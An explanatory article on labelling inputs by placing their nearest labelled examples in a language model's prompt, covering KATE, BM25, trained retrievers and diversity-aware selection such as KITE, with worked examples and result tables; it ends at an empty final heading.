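# Labelling new inputs by showing a language model their nearest labelled neighbours

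## How a query is labelled from its nearest labelled examples

Classification means giving each input one label from a fixed set, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review, or "refund" or "delivery" for a message to a shop. The traditional way to automate it is to train a model on thousands of labelled inputs, which adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output. Large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues, can classify inputs without this extra training. Someone writes a few labelled inputs into the prompt and adds a new input without a label, and the model continues the text, normally with a label. This is called in-context learning, which means performing a task from examples in the prompt without changing the model's weights. It drew wide attention in 2020 with GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175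 billion weights.

The query is the input that needs a label. A demonstration is an input shown in the prompt with its label, and k is the number of demonstrations per query. The demonstrations come from a labelled pool, a collection of inputs with known labels. In zero-shot use, the model receives an instruction but no demonstrations.

A pool may hold tens of thousands of labelled examples, but a prompt usually shows only a few, so someone has to choose them. In early work, researchers wrote a fixed set by hand or drew one at random and used it for every query, according to *In-context Learning with Retrieved Demonstrations for Language Models* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024). Random demonstrations are still the usual baseline, but accuracy can depend on which examples are drawn. In *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) drew five random sets of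 demonstrations for SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. GPT-3's accuracy was 94.6, 95.0, 95.8, 93.9 and 86.9% across the five runs, which differed only in their examples.

KATE ("Knn-Augmented in-conText Example selection", where kNN stands for "k nearest neighbours") selects new demonstrations for each query by taking the pool items that resemble it most. Many later methods follow the same outline but search the pool differently.

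### The procedure

A computer needs numbers to judge resemblance. An encoder, a neural network usually much smaller than the language model, turns a text into an embedding: a vector that represents the text, built so that texts of similar meaning get nearby vectors. The common measure of nearness between two embeddings u and v is cosine similarity,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

where u · v is the sum of the products of matching coordinates and ‖u‖ is the length of u. The result is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. Liu and colleagues used cosine similarity with some of their encoders and ordinary straight-line distance with another. For vectors of length 1 the choice makes no difference to the ranking, because the squared distance between them is 2 − 2cos(u, v).

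KATE then runs as follows.

1. The encoder turns every input in the pool into an embedding. This happens once, before any query arrives, and only the inputs go in, without their labels.
2. When a query arrives, the same encoder embeds it.
3. The retriever, the component that scores pool items against the query, computes the similarity between the query and every item, and sorts the items from most to least similar.
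4. The top k items are the query's nearest neighbours. They go into the prompt with their labels, the most similar first, and the query goes at the end with its label blank.
5. The language model continues the prompt, and the continuation is the answer.

The last step rests on probabilities. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Write C for the demonstrations, x for the query and y for an answer made of the tokens y₁ to y_T. The probability of the whole answer is then the product

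p(y | C, x) = p(y₁ | C, x) × p(y₂ | C, x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | C, x, y₁, …, y_{T−1}).

Liu and colleagues set GPT-3's temperature to 0, so it chose the most probable token at each position, and stopped its output at the first line break. With one-word labels, this amounts to choosing the label most likely to come next.

The similarity scores are not used after step 4. The language model receives the neighbours' texts and labels in order, but not their scores. A neighbour with similarity 0.96 is presented in the same way as one with similarity 0.6, so the retriever can affect the answer only through which examples it picks and the order it puts them in.

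The last step can also be done without a language model. The neighbour vote counts the labels among the k nearest neighbours and returns the most common one. If two labels tie, Liu and colleagues take the label of the most similar neighbour. The vote takes almost no computation once the embeddings exist, and it is the natural baseline for the full method, since there is little reason to use a language model that cannot outperform it on the same neighbours.

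### A worked example

Suppose a shop sorts messages under two labels, "refund" and "delivery", and a customer writes, "My parcel came late, can I have my money back?" Suppose also that the encoder produces vectors with only two coordinates, the first for talk of money and the second for talk of transport. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, which seldom have a plain meaning. The query gets the vector (0.8, 0.6). The pool has four labelled examples.

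| Item | Message | Vector | Label | Similarity to the query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | My parcel came late, and I had paid for express. | (0.6, 0.8) | delivery | 0.96 |
| D | The shoes are the wrong size, please return my payment. | (0.96, 0.28) | refund | 0.936 |
| A | I would like a refund. | (1, 0) | refund | 0.8 |
| C | Where is my parcel now? | (0, 1) | delivery | 0.6 |

Every vector here has length 1, so the cosine is the sum of products. For B it is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. For D it is 0.8 × 0.96 + 0.6 × 0.28 = 0.768 + 0.168 = 0.936.

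With k = 1 the only neighbour is B, and the vote returns "delivery". With k = 3 the neighbours are B, D and A, and the vote returns "refund" by two to one. A person sorting the shop's mail would presumably choose "refund" too, since the customer is asking for money. At k = 2 and k = 4 the labels split equally, and the tie-break picks B's label, "delivery". So of the four possible values of k, only k = 3 gives the right label. A change of 0.03 in a single similarity would put D ahead of B and change the other three answers to "refund".

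For the full method at k = 3, the prompt contains B's message followed by "delivery", D's message followed by "refund", A's message followed by "refund", and then the customer's message followed by an empty space for the label. The result depends on the model and can't be calculated by hand. Unlike the vote, the model has access to the wording of the query, including the request for money back.

### Where the method came from

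The neighbour vote is about seventy years older than GPT-3. Evelyn Fix and Joseph Hodges, statisticians at Berkeley, developed it for the United States Air Force's School of Aviation Medicine. They wanted to decide which of two populations a new observation came from, given a sample from each. The standard tool, the linear discriminant function, assumes that both populations follow normal distributions with the same covariance matrix, and many users worried that their data did not fit this assumption. In *Discriminatory Analysis*, Fix and Hodges (1951) proposed a rule that does not need it. The rule widens a region around the new observation until it contains k sample points, then compares how many came from each population. They proved that if k grows with the samples while becoming an ever smaller fraction of them, the rule's error rates approach those of the best procedure possible when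 both distributions are known exactly.

That result applies to unlimited data. In a further *Discriminatory Analysis* report, Fix and Hodges (1952) turned to small samples and to the version now in general use, which assigns an observation to the population that supplied the majority of its k nearest points. They called the case k = 1 the "rule of nearest neighbor" and k = 3 the "rule of two out of three". They compared the k = 1 rule to a doctor who makes a diagnosis by remembering an earlier patient with similar symptoms. For two normal populations whose means lie two standard deviations apart, a single nearest neighbour errs about 22.5% of the time even with very large samples, against 15.9% for the linear discriminant function, whose assumptions hold in that case. In 1967 Thomas Cover and Peter Hart showed that, with an unlimited sample and under mild conditions, the nearest-neighbour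 rule errs at most twice as often as the best possible rule.

Fix and Hodges also warned that the rule leaves the choice of distance to the user, and that a bad choice can make the rule useless. This warning applies directly to embeddings. In their example, two populations differ only in their first coordinate, but the distance measures only the second. Closeness under that distance is unrelated to which population a point comes from, so the rule is wrong half the time, no better than a coin toss.

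Shortly before KATE, Gao, Fisch and Chen (2020) put similar examples next to a language model's input in *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners*. They used RoBERTa-large, which is far smaller than GPT-3, and 16 labelled examples per class. For each input, they ranked the examples in each class by the cosine similarity of their embeddings to the input's, and drew one demonstration per class from the more similar half. On MRPC, which tests whether two sentences mean the same, the F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) was 74.5 without demonstrations. Demonstrations drawn uniformly lowered it to 70.9, while similar ones raised it to 77.8. On the other three tasks in that comparison, similar demonstrations scored 0.3 to 1.9 points higher than uniformly drawn ones.

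Gao and colleagues, however, trained the model's weights with the demonstrations in the prompt, so their method was not strictly in-context learning. They also made sure every label appeared in the prompt. KATE keeps the weights fixed and uses the nearest k examples whatever their labels, so all k may have the same label.

### The KATE experiments

Liu and colleagues first tested whether closer examples help. They sampled 100 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of factual questions with short answers. For each one, they gave GPT-3 either the 10 closest or the 10 farthest questions in the training set, along with their answers. GPT-3 gave an exactly correct answer to 46.0% of the questions with the closest examples and 31.0% with the farthest. A score on 100 questions has a standard error of about five points, so the result is better evidence that closeness helps than of how much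 it helps. The farthest examples are also an odd baseline, since nobody would choose them in practice.

The most important experiment for labelling compared nearest neighbours with random demonstrations. Liu and colleagues simulated a common situation, in which one source of text has labels and another needs them. They drew demonstrations from the SST-2 training set, which has about 67,000 items, many of them short fragments. The queries were the 25,000 test reviews of IMDB, a collection of full-length film reviews with the same two labels. Each prompt had three demonstrations, because more did not help. With random demonstrations, GPT-3 reached 87.95% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 2.74 points over five repetitions. The table gives the scores with neighbours from four versions of the encoder, all of them RoBERTa-large with different further training.

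| Further training of the encoder | Neighbour vote | GPT-3 with the neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.20% | 91.99% |
| Sentence pairs, for logical relation | not reported | 90.40% |
| Sentence pairs, for logical relation and then similarity | not reported | 90.20% |
| SST-2 sentiment labels | 92.46% | 93.43% |

In the top row, neighbours from the plain encoder raised GPT-3's accuracy by four points over random demonstrations, removing about a third of its errors. Yet a vote over those neighbours was right only half the time on a task with two labels, whether it used one neighbour or three. Fix and Hodges warned of a very similar case. The plain encoder apparently placed reviews near sentences that resembled them in some other respect, such as subject or phrasing, and whether those sentences were favourable was a matter of chance. The labels in the prompt therefore gave GPT-3 almost no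 information about the right answer, and its 91.99% accuracy must have come mostly from what it had already learned about favourable and unfavourable language.

In the bottom row, after the encoder had been trained on sentiment labels, it placed favourable texts near each other, and the vote alone, previously useless, reached 92.46% accuracy. GPT-3 added 0.97 points, or about 240 reviews in 25,000, which is a modest gain for a model of that size. Training on the labels of 67,000 SST-2 items had made the encoder a sentiment classifier, so this version of the method avoids training the large model but still trains a small one.

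The published version of the paper (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2022) added a comparison with ordinary training. T5, a language model with 3 billion weights, reached 95.2% on the IMDB reviews after training on SST-2, ahead of every version of KATE. Liu and colleagues argued that training needs access to the weights, which OpenAI did not give for GPT-3 at the time, and requires storing a separate large model for each task. They did not report a zero-shot score for IMDB, which would have shown how much of the 87.95% came from having demonstrations at all. GPT-3 is now several generations old, so the exact percentages are of historical interest, but the contrast between the two votes depends only on the encoder and would be the same today.

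Question answering, where the model has to produce an answer instead of choosing from a list of labels, gave similar results, with one exception. The figures are percentages of exactly correct answers.

| Demonstrations | Natural Questions | Web Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 28.6 | 41.0 | 59.2 |
| Neighbours, plain encoder | 40.0 | 47.7 | 57.5 |
| Neighbours, encoder trained on sentence pairs for logical relation and then similarity | 41.6 | 50.2 | 62.4 |
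| The nearest neighbour's answer, no language model | 24.0 | 23.9 | 26.2 |

On TriviaQA, neighbours from the plain encoder did worse than random examples. Training the encoder on sentence pairs, which had slightly worsened results on film reviews, made neighbours better than random examples here, presumably because it taught the encoder to recognise when two questions mean nearly the same thing. Neighbours also helped GPT-3 write sentences that describe tables, raising its score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference sentences, from 28.4 to 41.0.

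On Natural Questions, answers improved as k rose from 5 to 64, with both random demonstrations and neighbours, and neighbours were ahead throughout. The order of the 64 neighbours mattered little. The score was 41.6 with the most similar first, 42.8 with the most similar last, and between 42.0 and 42.5 for three random orders. On the other two question sets, putting the most similar first was slightly better than putting it last.

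Part of the gain on questions comes from neighbours that supply a fact the model does not have. One test question asked which garden served as the model for the Mughal Gardens of Rashtrapati Bhavan, the Indian president's residence. The retriever found a training question that asked the same thing in other words, with the answer "The Persian style of architecture", and GPT-3 replied "The Persian gardens", which matches the reference answer. With random demonstrations it replied "Shalimar gardens". The last row of the table suggests that such finds were common, since on Natural Questions the answer to the nearest training question, copied without change, was correct 24% of the time. In a task with two labels, the model already has both possible answers, so a neighbour can only help it choose between them.

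Liu and colleagues also used Natural Questions to measure the effect of pool size. They cut the training set down to pools of 1,000, 2,000, 5,000, 10,000, 30,000 and 70,000 questions and retrieved 64 neighbours from each. Scores rose with pool size for both encoders they tried, while scores with random demonstrations hardly changed. A random draw from 70,000 questions looks much like one from 1,000, but adding questions to the pool can only raise the similarity of the nearest neighbour or leave it unchanged. A larger pool is also more likely to contain the same question in other words.

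The guarantee covers only the similarity, not the label. In the parcel example, if the pool holds only A, C and D, the query's nearest neighbour is D, with a similarity of 0.936, and the vote at k = 1 returns "refund". Adding B raises the highest similarity to 0.96 and changes the label to "delivery".

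## Finding and choosing the neighbours

KATE scores each pool item on its own, by the cosine similarity between its general-purpose embedding and the new input's, and keeps the k best. Researchers have since tried other scores, which change what counts as similar. They have also tried other ways of choosing examples, which can avoid filling the prompt with k versions of the same one. Most of these alternatives need more computing, training or labelled data, so it matters how much each one helps.

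### Word overlap

BM25, a formula that search engines have used for decades, needs no encoder. It rates a pool text d by the words it shares with the query q:

BM25(q, d) = Σ IDF(t) × f(t, d) × (k₁ + 1) / ( f(t, d) + k₁ × (1 − b + b × |d| / L) ).

The sum runs over the distinct words t of the query. Here f(t, d) is the number of times t occurs in d, |d| is the length of d in words, and L is the average length of a text in the pool. IDF, the inverse document frequency, is large for rare words:

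IDF(t) = ln( 1 + (N − n(t) + 0.5) / (n(t) + 0.5) ),

where the pool holds N texts and n(t) of them contain t. The constant k₁, which has nothing to do with the number of demonstrations, sets how soon further repetitions of a word stop adding to the score. The constant b sets how heavily the formula marks down long texts, which contain more words by accident. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Dr.ICL*, a study of retrieved demonstrations with Google's PaLM models, used k₁ = 1.5 and b = 0.75.

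With those constants, the four messages in the shop example get these scores against "My parcel came late, can I have my money back?": B 3.61, C 1.24, A 0.82 and D 0.31. B scores far higher than the rest because no other message contains "came" or "late". D asks for a payment back and was the second-nearest message by embedding, but it comes last here because it shares only the word "my" with the query, and BM25 treats "money" and "payment" as unrelated strings. At k = 3 the neighbours are now B, C and A, and the vote returns "delivery" by two to one, whereas the vote with embedding neighbours returned "refund".

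BM25 does better when exact words matter, as with names, product codes or technical terms, and it is fast and needs little memory. Rubin, Herzig and Berant (2021), in *Learning To Retrieve Prompts for In-Context Learning*, tested it on three tasks that translate a request or question into formal steps. With GPT-Neo, an open model with 2.7 billion weights, BM25's neighbours led to the right output for 26.0, 52.9 and 46.1% of the inputs. Neighbours from Sentence-BERT, a widely used family of sentence encoders, gave 21.6, 48.7 and 43.6%. Randomly chosen demonstrations gave less than 9% on all three.

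### Sentence embeddings

An encoder can connect "money" with "payment" because it has learned from its training data which texts have similar meanings. The Sentence-BERT model in those tests learned from paraphrases, and GTR, the encoder that Luo and colleagues used, learned from search queries and passages that answer them. Neither kind of data includes the labels of the user's task, so the nearest neighbours are texts about the same thing as the input, and they help only to the extent that such texts have the same label.

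Li, Lv and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Demonstration Retriever for In-Context Learning*, ran one set of methods on 19 classification and multiple-choice tasks, again with GPT-Neo, and the results differed widely by task. On AG News, where the task is to label the topic of a news article, Sentence-BERT neighbours raised accuracy from 74.2% with random demonstrations to 88.3%. On MNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither, the same encoder raised accuracy only from 34.1% to 38.0%, and guessing gets 33.3%. On RTE, a smaller test of the same kind, the neighbours did worse than random demonstrations, at 49.8% against 55.6%.

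Two inputs can share a subject and most of their words but have opposite labels. For example, the pair "A man plays a guitar on stage" and "Nobody is making music" is a contradiction, but a close neighbour might be "A man plays a guitar in the park" and "Someone is making music", which is an entailment. Luo and colleagues measured how often the nearest neighbour had the right label on ANLI, another test with the same three labels. It did 34.75% of the time with GTR and 33.33% of the time with BM25, which is about as often as a random guess would be right.

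The choice of encoder can matter more than the choice between BM25 and embeddings. In *KITE*, Singh, Ghosal and colleagues (2025) tested five encoders on SST-5, which grades film-review sentences from very negative to very positive, with Qwen-2.5-1.5B as the language model. Plain nearest neighbours scored 49.0% with DistilBERT, 48.7% with MiniLM, 46.6% with BERT, 45.1% with E5 and 36.3% with RoBERTa. BM25 scored 47.9%, ahead of three of the five. A larger RoBERTa, without further training, also did poorly in KATE, where a vote among the neighbours it found was about as accurate as chance on film reviews. Among strong recent encoders the choice matters much less. Singh and colleagues compared OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large with NVIDIA's NV-Embed-v2 on four commercial models, and their average scores over seven datasets differed by less than one point on every model.

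### Embedding a description of the query

Another option is to keep the encoder and change the text that goes into it. An, Zhou and colleagues (2023) do this for translating questions into SQL, a database query language, in *Skill-Based Few-Shot Selection for In-Context Learning*. Embeddings of the raw questions find examples that mention similar things, such as other questions about students, but the useful examples are those whose SQL needs the same operations. Their method, Skill-KNN, therefore describes the operations each question needs and searches using those descriptions.

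An and colleagues wrote skill descriptions by hand for 16 examples. For instance, they described the question of how many different colleges a football team's players come from as requiring a join of two tables and a count of the distinct values in a column. Given these 16 examples, a language model then writes a description for every other pool item, and for each query when it arrives. The encoder embeds the descriptions, and the rest proceeds as in KATE, scoring each pool item by the cosine between its description and the query's.

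On the Spider dataset, GPT-4 got 76.1% of queries right with random demonstrations, 76.7% with neighbours found from the raw questions, and 81.3% with Skill-KNN. With the smaller code-cushman-002, neighbours found from the raw questions gave lower accuracy than random demonstrations, 67.6% against 72.2%. The test questions concern databases that do not appear in the pool, so a neighbour about the same entity helps little.

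The descriptions depend somewhat on the order of the 16 examples in the rewriting prompt. An and colleagues therefore generated several descriptions per text, each with the examples in a different order. One variant averages the embeddings of these descriptions, and another takes the highest similarity between any description of the query and any description of the pool item. With GPT-4, the first reached 82.7% and the second 82.3%.

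The method needs at least one language model call for every pool item and every query. It also deliberately discards information. A description such as "answer a factual question about a garden" would not have found the reworded question about the Mughal Gardens that helped GPT-3. The method is further limited for labelling because the most useful description of a customer's message is what the customer wants, and a model that can write "asks for money back" has nearly labelled the message already.

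### Retrievers that learn from the model's own answers

All of the scores so far are proxies for whether a demonstration makes the language model more likely to answer correctly. This can be measured directly for a pool item, because its correct label is known. Rubin and colleagues used such measurements to train a retriever called EPR ("efficient prompt retriever").

1. Take a training example with input x and correct output y. Use BM25 to find 50 candidate demonstrations whose outputs resemble y. Using the answer is legitimate here because this happens only during training.
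2. Put each candidate e alone in a prompt before x, and compute its score, s(e) = p(y | e, x), the probability that a language model assigns to the correct output.
3. Mark the five candidates with the highest scores as positives and the five with the lowest as negatives.
4. Repeat for every training example, and train two encoders on the results, one for queries and one for demonstrations.

Scoring every pair among 44,000 training examples would take almost two billion runs of the language model. Scoring only the 50 candidates that step 1 finds for each example takes 2.2 million.

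The pair of encoders in step 4 is a dual encoder. The query encoder E_X embeds the input, the demonstration encoder E_P embeds a pool item together with its output, and the similarity is the inner product sim(x, e) = E_X(x) · E_P(e). For one positive e⁺ and a set of negatives e₁⁻, e₂⁻ and so on, the training loss is

loss = −log [ exp(sim(x, e⁺)) / ( exp(sim(x, e⁺)) + Σ exp(sim(x, eⱼ⁻)) ) ].

The fraction is the positive's share of the total. Suppose the positive has similarity 2 and two negatives have 1 and 0. The share is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72 + 1) = 0.67, and the loss is 0.41. If the positive and the better negative swap places, the share falls to 0.24 and the loss rises to 1.41. Training lowers the loss by moving queries toward demonstrations that helped and away from those that did not. One negative comes from the low scorers in step 3, and the rest are demonstrations that belong to other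 queries in the same training batch. After training, the retriever is as quick as any other embedding search because it can embed the pool in advance.

With GPT-Neo as both scorer and answerer, EPR scored 31.9, 64.2 and 54.3% on the three translation tasks, compared with 26.0, 52.9 and 46.1% for BM25. For a test question about the code of the airport with the fewest flights, a retriever trained on word overlap between outputs found questions about destinations with the fewest flights. EPR found questions about the code of the city with the most students, which have a different subject but require the same sequence of steps. A retriever trained with GPT-Neo also helped much larger models, raising GPT-3's score on the first of the three tasks from 20.1 to 25.3%.

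Li and colleagues trained one retriever, UDR ("unified demonstration retriever"), for about 40 tasks at once, and changed the recipe in three places. For classification they divide by the total over all the labels,

s(e) = p(y | e, x) / Σ p(y′ | e, x),

where y′ runs over the possible labels, so the score depends only on how the correct label compares with the others. Their loss uses the whole ranking of the candidates, where EPR uses only a top group and a bottom group. For each pair in which candidate i ranks above candidate j, it adds

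(1/rᵢ − 1/rⱼ) × log( 1 + exp(sim(x, j) − sim(x, i)) ),

where rᵢ is the rank of candidate i. Confusing the first candidate with the tenth has weight 0.9, and confusing the ninth with the tenth has weight 0.01. They also let the half-trained retriever propose new candidates from the whole training set, which the language model then scores, so that useful examples with dissimilar outputs get a chance.

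| Demonstrations (GPT-Neo) | AG News | SST-2 | MNLI | Average of 19 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 74.2% | 57.7% | 34.1% | 47.3% |
| BM25 | 88.4% | 74.1% | 35.3% | 57.7% |
| Sentence-BERT | 88.3% | 84.3% | 38.0% | 61.6% |
| EPR | 89.9% | 87.9% | 54.3% | 68.8% |
| UDR | 91.5% | 92.4% | 73.8% | 73.2% |

UDR scores three points higher than Sentence-BERT on AG News, where topic and label coincide, and 36 points higher on MNLI. GPT-Neo scores at chance on MNLI with random demonstrations, so it apparently could not do the task, and most of UDR's 73.8% must come from the retriever. This is probably because a demonstration with the correct label usually makes that label more probable, and the demonstration encoder reads the labels. A retriever that learns to find helpful examples then learns, in part, to predict the query's label. KATE's encoder trained on film-review sentiment was explicitly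 trained to predict labels. Li and colleagues leave open how trained retrievers find informative demonstrations.

Training improves a retriever less when it is already strong. Luo and colleagues applied almost the same training method to GTR. They retrieved 100 candidates per question, scored them with a PaLM model of 62 billion weights, and tested the result on the version with 540 billion. Their motivating example was a puzzle about chickens and rabbits with 35 heads and 94 legs between them. An ordinary retriever tends to find facts about animals, while other problems in linear algebra would help the model more. Averaged over three tasks, the trained retriever raised accuracy from 49.8 to 51.1% with one demonstration. With several, it raised accuracy only from 54.6 to 54.8%, and the scores on Natural Questions and ANLI did not change.

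Part of the reason may be that EPR, UDR and the *Dr.ICL* retriever are trained on candidates given to the language model one at a time, but are then used to choose demonstrations for prompts that contain many. A demonstration that helps on its own may add nothing when the prompt already contains a similar one. *Learning to Retrieve In-Context Examples for Large Language Models* (Wang, Yang and Wei, 2023) describes a related method that trains a reward model on the language model's feedback and then trains the retriever to imitate the reward model.

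### Asking a decision model which neighbours would help

Training a retriever takes many runs of a language model and often has to be repeated for a new task. Song, Li and Xu (2026), in *Can Jev Improve Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning?*, tested an alternative that needs no training. Jev is a decision model, a language model built to take a question with fixed options and return a probability for each. Song and colleagues used two open decision models, JEV-9B with 9 billion weights and NeoJev-4B with 4 billion.

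For each query, an ordinary sentence encoder first retrieves the 20 nearest pool items by cosine similarity. The decision model then reads the task description, the query, and one candidate with its label, and decides whether the candidate would be a useful demonstration for classifying the query. The probability it gives to "true" becomes the candidate's score. The k candidates with the highest scores go into the prompt. Retrieving by embedding first saves compute because the decision model reads only 20 candidates per query instead of the whole pool.

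Song and colleagues compared this with plain neighbours on up to 2,000 test inputs from each of five datasets. In TREC, the label is the type of answer a question calls for, such as a person or a number. The table gives accuracy at 8 demonstrations for the two smaller language models.

| Dataset | Llama3.2-1B, plain neighbours | Reranked by JEV-9B | Reranked by NeoJev-4B | Qwen3-1.7B, plain neighbours | Reranked by JEV-9B | Reranked by NeoJev-4B |
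|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 79.00% | 87.00% | 89.20% | 76.80% | 87.40% | 90.20% |
| SST-2 | 65.48% | 61.58% | 61.12% | 88.76% | 91.51% | 92.43% |
| SST-5 | 39.10% | 45.65% | 44.80% | 44.45% | 48.85% | 51.70% |
| AG News | 90.60% | 90.55% | 92.00% | 91.25% | 91.35% | 92.15% |
| MNLI | 46.35% | 52.45% | 49.95% | 67.95% | 72.35% | 74.15% |
| Average | 64.11% | 67.45% | 67.41% | 73.84% | 78.29% | 80.13% |

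Reranking raised accuracy on Llama3.2-1B by an average of 3.34 points with JEV-9B and 3.30 with NeoJev-4B, and on Qwen3-1.7B by 4.45 and 6.29. Much of the gain came from TREC, and accuracy on AG News hardly changed, as with the trained retrievers. On SST-2, reranking lowered Llama3.2-1B's accuracy by about four points. That model labelled 89.68% of the SST-2 sentences correctly with no demonstrations, so it was using the examples badly whichever ones it got. With a single demonstration, reranking also lowered Llama3.2-1B's average over the five datasets, from 60.63% to 57.73% with JEV-9B and to 59.46% with NeoJev-4B.

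Both decision models replaced a substantial share of the embedding's choices, and the number replaced generally grew with k. To test whether the replacements were better, Song and colleagues gave the language model each demonstration alone and recorded whether it labelled the query correctly. They subtracted the success rate of the discarded neighbours from that of their replacements. The difference was mostly positive, more consistently on Qwen3-1.7B. On Llama3.2-1B it was negative for SST-2 and MNLI, even though accuracy on MNLI rose with the full set of 8 demonstrations. So how well a demonstration works alone does not determine how well it works alongside others. Relying on individual value is also the weak point in how the trained retrievers learn.

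Song and colleagues left out an important baseline, which is how well the two decision models label the test inputs themselves. To judge whether a labelled example will help classify a query, a decision model may first have to work out the query's label, and it may then favour examples with that label. If so, some of the gain comes from the decision model's own answer, passed on through the choice of demonstrations. The baseline would show whether the language model adds anything.

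Of two larger language models, Llama3.1-8B gained more from reranking than Qwen3-8B at 8 demonstrations. On Llama3.1-8B, reranking added 2.77 points with JEV-9B and 3.46 with NeoJev-4B, about as much as on the smaller Llama. On Qwen3-8B it added only 1.23 and 1.54. The Llama3.1-8B gains are uncertain because the study's tables give two different accuracies for plain neighbours on that model at 4 demonstrations, 74.80% and 78.47%.

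Because 20 extra decisions per query take a lot of computation, Song and colleagues also trained a small network to imitate the decision model, and used it to search for good combinations of four demonstrations. The better of the two networks beat plain neighbours by 1.84 points on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 0.96 points on Qwen3.8-Flash, two stronger commercial models, on 500 inputs per dataset.

### Choosing a set

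Every method so far, except Song and colleagues' search for combinations, scores each candidate separately and so cannot account for repetition among them. If the pool holds eight near-identical complaints about late parcels, a query about a late parcel retrieves all eight, and the last seven add little to the first.

Levy, Bogin and Berant (2022), in *Diverse Demonstrations Improve In-context Compositional Generalization*, studied a case where choosing the k nearest neighbours by similarity alone does serious damage. The model must turn requests into programs, and the test requests combine parts that rarely or never occur together in the pool of labelled examples. For "Book a meeting with Jake's supervisor", the model needs one example that books a meeting and another that looks up a supervisor, but the k nearest may all be meetings with Jake.

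Cover-LS starts with T5, a smaller language model trained to guess the program. It breaks the guesses into fragments, which are connected pieces of the program's structure, and sorts them from largest to smallest. For each fragment that no chosen example contains yet, it looks at the pool items that contain it and adds the one most similar to the new input, then drops from the pool every item with the same program template. It continues until it has k examples, 24 in the main tests.

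On a calendar and staff-directory dataset whose pool included only 32 examples that combine the two subjects, Codex, an OpenAI model for code, got 50.3% of programs right with the top k and 73.5% with Cover-LS. With none of those examples in the pool, Cover-LS fell to 0.3%, while the top k got 17.0%. T5 had not been trained on any combined programs and could not predict them, so Cover-LS covered the wrong fragments. A simpler version got 35.3% because it covers the words of the request and needs no prediction. When test requests resembled the pool, Cover-LS improved on the top k by much less, from 81.7 to 86.0% on the same dataset and from 86.3 to 88.7% on questions about US geography. Most labelling jobs are closer to this case, since a single label has no parts to combine.

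Topics offer a way to carry the idea over to questions with fixed answers. Kweon, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning*, train a small network to estimate, from an embedding, how strongly a text involves each topic in a long list. They also estimate how well the language model already knows each topic, from its zero-shot accuracy on the pool. Their method, TopicK, then gives a pool item d this relevance to the query x:

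r(x, d) = Σ a_t(x) × a_t(d) / m_t.

The sum runs over topics t, a_t is the network's estimate for a text, and m_t is the language model's estimated knowledge. An item scores highly if it covers topics that are needed for the query and for which m_t is low. TopicK adds a weighted cosine similarity to this score and chooses items one at a time. After each choice, a_t(d) counts only the coverage that d would add to the items already chosen.

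One science question asks for the name of organisms that mainly eat plants. A method that picks the demonstrations that most reduce the model's uncertainty chose a second question about carnivores, while TopicK chose one about herbivores, which is the answer. On QNLI, which asks whether a sentence answers a question, using TopicK instead of plain neighbours to choose five demonstrations raised GPT-4o-mini from 82.5 to 86.5% and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite from 77.5 to 84.2%. On a test of everyday knowledge, the gains were 1.7 and 1.4 points. When Kweon and colleagues removed the rule against repeated coverage, a small Llama model lost 1.7 of the 2.0 points it had gained on medical questions. TopicK requires one zero-shot run over the whole pool for each language model.

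### KITE's objective

KITE, from Singh and colleagues, treats choosing demonstrations as a regression problem, and needs neither topics nor program fragments. It aims to select the k examples from which a simple model, kernel ridge regression, would predict best at the given query. Singh and colleagues use this model only to derive a selection rule and do not suppose that a language model works the same way.

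A kernel κ(x, x′) is a similarity between two embeddings, such as their inner product. The derivation bounds the simple model's error at the query z, and the bound shrinks as the chosen set S accounts for more of z. What S has not yet accounted for appears in the residual similarity

κ_S(x, x′) = κ(x, x′) − κ(x, S) (K_S + βI)⁻¹ κ(S, x′).

Here κ(x, S) is the list of similarities between x and the members of S, K_S is the table of similarities among those members, I is the identity matrix, and β is a small constant, 0.02 in the experiments. If x is a near copy of something in S, then κ_S(x, x) is close to zero. KITE builds the set one example at a time, and each time adds the x that maximises

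κ_S(z, x)² / (β + κ_S(x, x)) + λ log(β + κ_S(x, x)).

The first term, relevance, rewards an example for matching the part of the query that the set does not yet cover. The second term, diversity, rewards an example for being unlike those already in the set, regardless of the query, and λ sets the weight of this term.

The shop example illustrates the rule, with the inner product as the kernel and λ = 0.5. When S is empty, all four messages have the same diversity term, so KITE picks B, the nearest neighbour. Plain search, which uses relevance alone, picks D second, because D has a relevance of 0.085 and A has 0.083. But D resembles B much more than A does. After multiplying by λ, the diversity term is −0.47 for D and −0.20 for A, so KITE picks A, the plain request for a refund.

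Adding examples one at a time does not always find the best possible set. Singh and colleagues prove that it achieves at least a fraction 1 − e^(−γ) of the largest possible reduction in the error bound, where γ depends on how the examples' contributions combine. Their estimates of γ on real datasets are mostly between 0.7 and 0.9, which corresponds to a guarantee of 50 to 59%. The guarantee applies only to the simple regression model, so the evidence for KITE with language models comes from the experiments.

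The tests used seven classification datasets with up to 500 queries each, a pool of 2,000 examples and OpenAI embeddings. CEIL, another baseline, picks sets of examples with a determinantal point process, a probability model that favours items that are relevant and unlike each other. The table gives average accuracy with 10 demonstrations.

| Model | Plain neighbours | KITE | KITE's gain in points | BM25 | CEIL |
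|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 80.6% | 81.4% | 0.8 | 80.0% | 81.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.1% | 83.0% | 1.9 | 81.8% | 81.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.0% | 85.1% | 2.1 | 83.0% | 84.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 82.1% | 83.0% | 0.9 | 80.8% | 82.6% |

### When plain embedding search is enough

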